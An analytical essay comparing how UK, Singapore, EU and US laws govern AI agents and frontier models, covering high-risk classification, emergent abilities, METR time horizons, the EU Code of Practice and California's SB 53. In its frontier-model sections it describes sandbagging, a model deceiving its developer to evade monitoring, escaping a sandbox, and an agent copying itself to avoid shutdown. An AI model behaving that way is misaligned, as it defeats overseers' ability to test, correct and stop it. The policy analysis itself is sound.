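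The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the four, gave more detail in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) explains that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system whether they built it or bought it. They should understand how much autonomy it has and what controls it needs in real time. The firm must also avoid causing foreseeable harm to consumers, a duty wide enough to cover bad actions as well as bad decisions.

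Albu also describes advice that companies on the other side of a transaction should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what its user has allowed it to do, and whether to accept payments on its instructions. A technology company may need authorisation if its agent arranges loans, makes payments or gives financial advice, whatever the company calls itself. This could put some AI developers under a financial regulator for the first time, though only for those activities.

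If a London landlord's AI agent paid a roofer eleven times, the landlord would still not have to answer to any of the four regulators for the payments. The FCA regulates the landlord's bank but not the landlord. The competition regulator also enforces consumer law, but a landlord paying for repairs to a rental business isn't a consumer. The data-protection regulator would take an interest if the agent leaked tenants' records, and the communications regulator has no obvious role. The joint statement clarifies existing duties but can't create new ones for the landlord.

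Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Unlike the financial regulator's guidelines, it applies to organisations in any sector. It advises them to assess the risks before deploying an agent and to limit its tools, permissions and autonomy accordingly. It also advises them to make specific people accountable for the agent and to require approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. They should also test and monitor the agent and tell users what it can do.

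A landlord would learn more about preventing duplicate payments from this framework than from Colorado's statute. But the framework is voluntary, so a Singaporean landlord could ignore it without penalty, while remaining legally accountable for whatever the agent did.

### Who is left outside

The argument that existing law suffices is mostly right for a large regulated firm. The Dublin bank must test its systems, report major failures and control its suppliers, and a broker that let an agent place orders would need the same limits as one that used a simple formula. Firms also seem cautious. About 100 British firms completed the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the FCA. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), 80% of respondents had deployed agents, but only 2% gave them high autonomy, and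 fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within a year.

The argument is weaker for companies without a sector regulator. Its defenders can reply that legislators had good reason to leave landlords out, because a landlord who overpays a roofer bears the loss and can't bring down the payment system, and yearly resilience tests would cost many landlords more than they would save. That reply is persuasive when the loss stays with the company that chose the agent, but less so for the car-rental businesses that depended on PocketOS, because they had no say in what its coding agent could delete.

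Personal agents are even harder to regulate this way, because an individual has no compliance department. If a tenant's own agent sends her deposit to a fraudster, her bank has duties, but she isn't expected to have an incident plan. It may also be unclear whether she authorised the payment, which can affect her right to a refund. Loosemore raises a related concern about agents that deal with public services on citizens' behalf. The DRCF's members focus mainly on consumers, and Loosemore knew of no senior figure in the British government who had published a position on such agents.

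Operational-risk rules mainly protect the firm, its clients and the financial system, so outsiders get less protection than customers do. Knight's trades contributed to price moves of more than 10% in 37 stocks, and some other investors got worse prices as a result. The SEC could treat these effects as part of the problem because it is responsible for the whole market. No regulator has a comparable responsibility for volunteer programmers like Scott Shambaugh, or for roofers who spend their evenings answering agents' requests for quotes.

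A financial firm can be fully responsible in law for an AI system that it barely understands, while the developer that does understand it may have no financial supervisor. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that outside suppliers provide more than half of the AI systems that matter most to firms in the Bank's survey. Only 24% of respondents claimed a deep understanding of such systems, according to 凤凰网, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances about security.

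Banks also depend on the same suppliers, a problem none of them can solve alone. In the survey, three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships firms reported. The European Central Bank has found that relying on a few AI providers can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). If forty banks all switched to the same backup model at once, their plans could fail even if each plan was sensible on its own.

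Limits at each firm don't prevent this kind of harm in markets either. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that agents responding to similar information could amplify volatility, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). If 200 agents sold the same bond within a minute, every order could be within its firm's limits and the price could still collapse.

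DORA partly addresses this by letting European authorities designate technology suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. The first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including large cloud providers but not OpenAI or Anthropic. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control this gives regulators over American cloud companies, since the list includes only some of their EU subsidiaries. *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers could also come under direct oversight as financial firms depend on them more.

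Britain has similar powers over critical suppliers but has been slower to use them. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) quotes the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complaining in April that the powers were "sitting unused". The finance ministry had not committed to bringing major AI and cloud companies into the regime by the end of the year. The Bank of England's deputy governor had already rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in a letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026).

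DORA would place an AI developer under direct oversight only because financial firms depend on it, and that oversight would deal mainly with keeping the developer's service secure and available. A landlord who used the same model might benefit from fewer outages, but the landlord's agent could still pay a roofer eleven times while the model was running without interruption.

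## Systems without a fixed purpose and abilities discovered late

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. The provider states a purpose before selling the system, and the strictest duties apply if that purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. But an AI agent for office work can do hundreds of jobs, including some that nobody had thought of when it was sold.

### How the EU identifies high-risk systems

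Article 6 of the Act provides two routes to high-risk status. The product route covers AI that is a product under one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if an outside body has to check the product's safety. Software that stops an overloaded lift from moving would probably qualify. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, clarified that software that only adds convenience or efficiency isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

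The other route, which matters more for office software, is the list of uses in Annex III. The uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas qualifies only if its specific use is on the list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, describe the list as exhaustive.

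If the Denver property company moved to Dublin, the results would differ from those under Colorado's statute. Shortlisting applicants for a caretaker's job would be a high-risk use because recruitment is on the list. Paying the roofer and ranking tenants for a private flat are not on the list, but an agent that scored how reliably each prospective tenant would pay might be evaluating creditworthiness, which is.

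Even a listed use can escape under Article 6(3). A provider may exempt its system if the system is meant to do only one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that comes later

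The reasoning behind all four is that such a system typically doesn't "materially influence" the outcome of a decision. According to the Act's preamble, this means the system has no impact on the decision's substance, and so none on its outcome. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for could be exempt, but software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" for an official probably could not, because the label affects what the official reads. A system that profiles people, for example by evaluating their reliability or performance at work, can never use the exemption.

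The EU's test is therefore partly decision-centred. Its exemption uses much the same idea of influence as Colorado's statute, although some listed uses, such as identifying faces at a distance, don't depend on a decision about anyone's access to something. But a provider must classify its system before putting it on the market, even if no customer ever uses it to decide anything. The provider also can't avoid the rules just by adding a human reviewer, whereas a competent reviewer can take a system outside California's regulations.

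Providers assess their own eligibility for the exemption. They must document the assessment and register the system in an EU database. A national authority can later challenge the result, and it can penalise a provider that misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

In its draft, the European Commission addresses agents by treating linked components as a single system if their joint output materially influences an individual decision. A provider therefore couldn't split a recruitment agent into a "sorter" and a "summariser" and exempt both. One passage appears to deny the exemption to anything that forms part of an agentic system. Read literally, that would include a component that only converted CVs to plain text, which seems too strict. But the Commission counts linked actions only if together they serve a listed purpose.

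### What is an office agent for?

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission wants the description to leave "no ambiguity" about the system's scope. For an office agent, a complete list of tasks would soon be out of date, and a short description like "helps property managers with administration" would leave it unclear whether the agent's purpose includes hiring a caretaker.

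The draft guidelines are meant to stop providers from avoiding high-risk classification by being vague about a system's purpose. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its purpose will include those uses and it will be classified as high-risk. This applies especially where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. For example, an agent would be high-risk if the provider's terms forbid using it for recruitment but its website shows the agent ranking CVs.

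DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, argues instead that the user of a general-purpose tool defines its intended purpose by determining its specific use, and so may take on the provider's duties. This fits how people use such tools, but it is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which refers to the provider's intention. The Commission's approach follows the text more closely and gives providers a reason to describe their products honestly.

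But nearly every use on the list is feasible for a capable general-purpose agent, so a provider that wants to avoid high-risk status will probably exclude the whole list. Customers will then buy an agent that can shortlist caretakers very well, and some will use it for that even though the provider has told them not to.

The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission expects to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

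### When the customer changes the purpose

Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. If the Dublin landlord configured a general office agent to shortlist caretakers, the landlord could therefore need a risk-management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements) for software it didn't build.

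The original provider stops being the provider of that particular system but must help the new one. In July 2026 the European Union rewrote Article 25(2) to require the original provider to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted access for testing. This improves on the 2024 text, which referred only in general terms to information, technical access and other assistance.

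The amendment kept an exception that weakens it considerably. The original provider owes none of this help if it has "clearly specified" that customers are not to turn its system into a high-risk one. The draft guidelines encourage general-purpose providers to make such statements, so the landlord would often have all the duties without a right to the documents. Read literally, the exception would also cancel the sentence that releases the original provider from its own duties. Legislators presumably didn't intend that, because the text then covers only cooperation and documentation.

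Article 25(4) also helps a little by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including suppliers of AI models, to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. A large bank could negotiate this agreement. A landlord with forty flats would more likely receive a standard contract that forbids the use. The landlord might then go back to reading the CVs itself, and a defender of the Act could reasonably call that a success.

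None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for products. The European Union moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, notes that the Commission first proposed tying the start to the availability of standards and guidance, but legislators preferred fixed dates.

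Systems already on sale when the rules start get a further grace period, which lasts until their design changes significantly. The European Union clarified that this covers a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A recruitment agent launched for other customers in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years if its maker avoided significant changes, which could discourage the maker from improving it.

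### Accuracy at what?

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state this level, and how it measured accuracy, in the instructions for use.

A credit score can easily meet this requirement. A lender might test a score on 10,000 old loans, of which 400 defaulted. If the score flags 1,000 borrowers as risky and 300 of them defaulted, it has caught 75% of the defaults and wrongly flagged 700 of the other 9,600 borrowers, or about 7%. Another lender can compare those figures with a rival product's, and a regulator can ask for separate figures for men and women. The figures are imperfect because the lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. But everyone agrees on what a default is, and the old records are easy to reuse.

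"Sort out the heating in flat 12" has no such record, because booking an engineer for Tuesday at €180 and booking one for Friday at €120 could both be right. As with the bank's complaints agent, someone has to judge the result, and how they judge it makes a large difference. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a guide by the research organisation METR to its own measurements, reports that agents score substantially lower when people assess their work as a whole than when an automatic test checks it.

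Demonstrating high reliability takes a lot of testing, even when people agree on what counts as success. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs 299 independent tasks with no failures, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. If a skilled person does the same tasks for comparison and each takes eight hours, the total is 2,392 hours, more than a year of full-time work, for one type of task and one version of the agent. METR doesn't publish 99% figures partly because it would need many more tasks.

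A provider could reply that Article 15 doesn't require any of this for the heating, which isn't a high-risk use. The provider would need to declare accuracy only for shortlisting caretakers, which it could test on a few hundred old applications. This is probably the most sensible way to comply. But an agent may do more than rank a fixed set of CVs. It might look up a candidate online, email a former employer and interpret a two-line reply. An accuracy figure based on the old applications would cover only the final ranking.

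### Abilities that nobody planned

A provider can describe only the uses it knows about, so it may miss uses that depend on emergent capabilities. These are capabilities that developers neither trained for specifically nor predicted. AI researchers have often used a narrower definition. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. They collected dozens of tasks on which performance stayed close to chance until models reached a certain size, then improved sharply.

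Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo disputed this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If a model has to get a ten-digit answer exactly right, and its errors on the digits are independent, steady progress on each digit looks like a sudden leap:

| Accuracy on each digit | Chance that all ten digits are right |
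|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A scoring method that gave partial credit would show gradual improvement throughout. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps in ability on one large set of tests occurred under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

Later work partly supported both sides, suggesting that sudden jumps in ability are not purely an illusion but are partly predictable. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models stayed at chance on some tasks until their general error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues trained smaller models briefly on a task and used the results to forecast when larger models would manage it without such training. In some cases they could predict the ability in models trained with up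 to four times as much computing power.

This dispute matters less for regulation than it might appear. Many harms are all-or-nothing, like the ten-digit answer. A website attack that is 90% correct usually fails, while a fully correct one gets in, so the scoring method that exaggerates jumps may best track the danger. Forecasting an ability also requires someone to think of testing for it, and a company that sells an agent for property managers has little reason to check whether the agent can hack into a bank's systems.

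A model can develop an ability even when its developer has tried to remove the relevant training data. OpenAI removed non-English web pages from the training data for its 2019 model GPT-2, but the model could still translate some French into English, if poorly. The researchers later found about ten megabytes of French remaining in the data.

A more serious example came in April 2026, when Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly trained Claude Mythos Preview to find and exploit security flaws. It attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. An expert could have guessed that this skill would improve, because Anthropic had deliberately trained its models to write code, but the size of the improvement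 would have been much harder to guess.

### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

METR's "time horizon" measure gives some idea of the pace. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

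At that pace, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year and about 22-fold over the sixteen months by which the EU postponed its rules for Annex III systems. That doesn't make an agent 22 times as dangerous, but an assessment written in August 2026 might describe an agent that fixes a small bug, while the product on sale in December 2027 could take on a project lasting weeks.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could be wrong too if METR recruited stronger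 people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out with the available data.

Experts have trouble keeping up as well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited a 14 January forecast that the horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 led at the time with about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about twelve, and by early March Cotra, by then at METR, thought the forecast much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, although the harder tasks make the two difficult to compare. The estimate for the successor had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so even a careful assessor would have struggled to say what had changed.

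Progress is also uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful. A provider therefore can't assume that an agent that has become much better at coding has also become better at judging which tenant's complaint is urgent, and would have to test the two separately.

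Estimates of a model's abilities can change even when the model doesn't. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% (METR, 2026). An assessment can be wrong on the day it is written because the tests weren't good enough, and nobody may notice until better tests exist.

A customer's actions can also make an assessment for a stated use out of date. A provider might assess an agent in January as a tool for maintenance and correspondence, which is not a high-risk use. In March, a landlord connects it to the building's electronic keys. In May, a letting agency starts using it to shortlist caretakers. In July, the provider replaces the underlying model with a newer one. In September, a security researcher finds that the original model could break into websites all along. The January assessment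 might have been competent, but by the autumn a regulator could learn little from it about the agent's risks.

### Do existing duties to reassess solve this?

The strongest reply is that the AI Act already provides for systems that change. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks continuously and update their analysis regularly. Article 72 requires them to monitor the systems after sale and use what they learn in that analysis. A system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the first assessment didn't plan for and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. Some deployers must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that they must update this assessment if relevant elements change during use.

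This reply is largely right for a credit score or a recruitment tool. A provider that followed Articles 9 and 72 properly would notice if an update made its shortlists worse, and the duty applies even if no applicant complains. The Act is considerably better in this respect than Colorado's statute, whose main duties to applicants begin with notice and an explanation.

But these duties belong to high-risk systems, and the January assessment put the agent outside that category:

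| What happens after the assessment | If the agent is already high-risk | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| A landlord connects it to electronic keys | The provider should review the risk if monitoring reveals it | No duty to reassess, unless the new use is on the list |
| A letting agency uses it to shortlist caretakers | The provider should already have assessed this use if it is part of the stated purpose | The agency may become the provider of a high-risk system |
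| The provider replaces the underlying model | A new conformity assessment, if the change is substantial and unplanned | No duty to reassess, unless the purpose changes |
| A researcher finds an old ability to break into websites | The provider should update its risk analysis | No duty under the high-risk rules |

The case in the last row is the hardest to fix by redefining "modification", because nobody modified anything. The agent already had the ability in January and the provider described its purpose accurately, but people only discovered the ability later. Article 9 can deal with this for a high-risk system, since new knowledge is a reason to revisit the risks. For any other system, the high-risk rules don't require anyone to act on the discovery. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) summarises the EU approach as regulating systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability,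 so the developer of the underlying model may have duties if the model is among the most capable.

It is also unclear whether the replacement model counts as a substantial modification. CERRE notes that AI systems change frequently as the underlying technology develops, and the Commission was still preparing guidance on substantial modification in June 2026. If every new model counted, a provider that updated its agent every ten weeks could spend most of the year on assessments. But if planned updates didn't count, a provider could describe its plans broadly enough to cover almost any new model.

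The rule for people who modify general-purpose models avoids this by setting a numerical threshold. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission assumes that a company becomes the model's provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. This threshold is easy to apply, but it would miss most changes to an agent. Giving an agent the password to a bank account requires no training, and probably changes what it can do to a landlord's finances more than months of extra training would.

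Legislators also let the Commission, which reviews the list of high-risk uses every year, add to it without a new act of Parliament. However, it can add uses only within the eight existing areas, and only if they pose risks at least as great as those already listed. It could perhaps add private tenant screening as an essential service. It would have trouble adding an agent that pays bills, deletes files or turns out to be good at breaking into websites, because none of those abilities belongs to a particular area.

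## How frontier-model frameworks work and what they leave out

If a researcher discovers that the model behind an office agent has always been able to break into websites, the EU's high-risk rules may not require anyone to respond. But frontier-model frameworks may require the model's developer to respond, because they depend on what a model can do and apply before any customer has chosen a use for it.

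The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products other companies build on those models. The impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is this advanced if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

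The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can meet these duties. The duties are law, but the Code is voluntary and a developer may comply in another way. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code creates a presumption of conformity with the Act, but the Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

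### Assessing a model under the EU Code

Under the Code, a developer starts by listing risks, which it identifies in two ways. First, it considers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and determines which are systemic for its model. The Code's examples range from major accidents to the concentration of power.

On the second track, the developer has no choice. Every signatory must assess four risks:

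- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The Code also lists features of a model that could lead to a systemic risk, and many of them describe agents. They include long-term planning, access to tools, conflict with other AI systems, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the same position would have. The list also includes "lack of performance reliability", but unreliability matters under the Code only if it leads to a systemic risk, and the Act limits those to risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities. Paying a roofer's invoice eleven times is not such a risk, because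 a much older model could make the same mistake and would probably make it more often.

For each risk it identifies, the developer writes scenarios, gathers outside evidence such as records of past incidents, and tests the model. The tests must include open-ended exploration that looks for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". They must also show the model's full capabilities. If customers will connect a model to a web browser and a code editor, the developer has to test it with similar tools, not just ask it questions about hacking. The developer also has to match the skill of the attackers in its scenarios and reduce the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

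This does much to address abilities that nobody planned. The provider of an office agent is unlikely to test its hacking skills, but a model developer that follows the Code must test for them. Testers still need enough time and imagination to find abilities they don't expect, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. Independent outside evaluators must also take part, unless the model is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed or the developer can't find anybody qualified.

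The developer then decides whether each risk is acceptable. For the four mandatory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Suppose a company's top tier for cyberattacks begins when a model completes 50% of a set of difficult break-ins, and its new model completes 43%. The Code requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements and safeguards that attackers get around. If an outside team had raised the previous model's score by nine points with better tools, the company should probably treat the new model as having reached the tier.

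If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess it. It could filter users' requests, train the model to refuse some of them, or give access only to vetted customers at first. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this cycle continues until every identified risk is acceptable.

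The main weakness is that the developer sets its own tiers. The company in the example could have chosen 70% instead of 50%. It would have to justify that number in a report to the European Commission's AI Office, but it wouldn't need the office's approval before release. The office normally gets the report by the release date and can sometimes agree to wait another 15 business days for the full version.

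The developer also has to protect an unreleased model from theft. The Code's standard outside attacker is a team of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The developer must also guard against its own staff and the model itself, for instance by running the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment it shouldn't be able to leave.

### After the release

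A signatory has to keep monitoring a model once customers are using it, and to give outside evaluators free access to run their own tests. The developer normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

The developer must update its report to the AI Office if it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Such reasons include the model gaining access to new tools, a change in how customers use it, and better testing methods that show the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate. For its most capable models, the developer must send an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

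The Code therefore covers the researcher's discovery in September if the ability to break into websites affects a systemic risk. This is an advantage over the high-risk rules.

Serious incidents have separate deadlines. Depending on the harm, a developer has between two and fifteen days after learning that its model was involved to send a first report. This requirement covers harms much smaller than a catastrophe, including a single death. A developer might also have to report a deletion like the one at PocketOS as serious harm to property, if lost data counts as property.

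### How SB 53 works

California relies more on public disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The full text is in the AGORA database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The statute applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

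A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and limits catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors, secures its models and responds to incidents. It must follow that framework and review it at least once a year. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a report, but it need only give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions.

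The definition of catastrophic risk has two parts, and a risk must satisfy both. First, a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Second, the incident must involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
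- evading the control of its developer or user

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualties and the types of conduct as alternatives, which makes the law look much broader than it is.

Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Two of the four kinds of incident in the statute require a death or bodily injury, caused either by a loss of control over the model or by someone stealing or tampering with its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

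In the fourth kind, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, but it doesn't have to cause any injury or damage.

The two reporting systems give quite different results:

| Event involving a covered model | First report under the EU Code | Report under SB 53 |
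|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of a power grid | Within 2 days | Only if it also meets California's definition |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Within 5 days | Only if it also meets California's definition |
| One death after a loss of control | Within 10 days | Within 15 days |
| Serious damage to one company's property | Within 15 days | Usually none below $1 billion |
| Dangerous deception of the developer that harms nobody | No fixed deadline unless it leads to a listed harm | Within 15 days |

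California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. For a company that barely qualifies as large, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk for developers and gives the state no power to stop a release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, notes that the bill doesn't prescribe particular standards for developers' disclosures. A company must keep the promises in its framework, and the attorney general can enforce them. But the more a company promises, the easier it is to penalise, so a cautious lawyer might recommend a vague framework.

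Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. According to the Committee's analysis, they dropped a plan to require independent audits from 2030, raised the $100 million revenue threshold and cut the $10 million maximum penalty. They also made developers' assessments of internal use confidential, which earlier versions would have made public.

Legislators have a good reason to start with light duties. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. That will work only if the reports it requires are informative, and Singer and colleagues say California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

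### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Singer and colleagues. New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also included a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and reduced the fines but kept the 72-hour deadline.

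The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" from the White House and leading AI companies as a route to self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier models unanswered.

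California's legislators removed outside audits from SB 53, so the accord could be a stronger check on companies than the statute is. But if a company abandons a voluntary commitment, a regulator may be unable to enforce it.

### Risks that exist before any decision

*California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), by the law firm O'Melveny, contrasts SB 53 with Colorado's original AI act, and the contrast still holds for the statute that replaced Colorado's act. If a model gives someone detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, a decision-centred rule doesn't apply, because no company has used the output to decide a person's access to housing or work. Under the EU Code and SB 53, the developer should have tested the model for that ability before release.

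Autonomy is another example. An agent that copies itself to another server to avoid being shut down hasn't made a decision about a person, such as refusing them a loan. Both frameworks still treat loss of control as a serious risk, and a developer has to consider it even if it has never happened.

The frameworks also cover some internal uses of models that Colorado's statute leaves out. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must consider whether such use could lead to a catastrophe, including through a model that gets around the company's oversight. It must send a summary of any assessment to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it communicates to the office.

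The EU Code requires lighter tests throughout development, at points the developer chooses in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. But it requires the full assessment, with outside evaluators, only before the model goes on the market and when certain later changes occur. A developer could therefore use a powerful model internally for months with only the lighter tests, as long as those tests revealed nothing that required a full assessment.

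Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the research organisation METR, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster.

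That may well be true, and it would be a good reason to keep them from the public. SB 53 lets companies make similar redactions to the documents it requires them to publish, as long as they describe what they removed and why. It makes sense for a government office to see more than the public, which is partly why California has developers send the internal-use summaries to an emergency agency. But a summary may leave out the same evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

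### More than 50 people or $1 billion

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes nearly everything that goes wrong with office agents. Suppose 21,000 landlords' agents each overpay a roofer by $48,000 because of the same change to an accounting program, for a total of just over $1 billion. Even if a court treated this as one incident, and the overpayments as lost property, the risk wouldn't qualify, because paying a genuine invoice too many times is neither a cyberattack nor theft. The risk might qualify if the agents had kept paying after the landlords told them to stop, since they would arguably have evaded their users' control.

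The threshold excludes much worse events too. If an agent managing a care home's heating could plausibly cause 30 deaths in one winter night, its developer wouldn't have to address that risk in its framework. The developer would still have to report the deaths afterwards if they resulted from a loss of control over a frontier model, but probably not if the agent had misread the thermostat.

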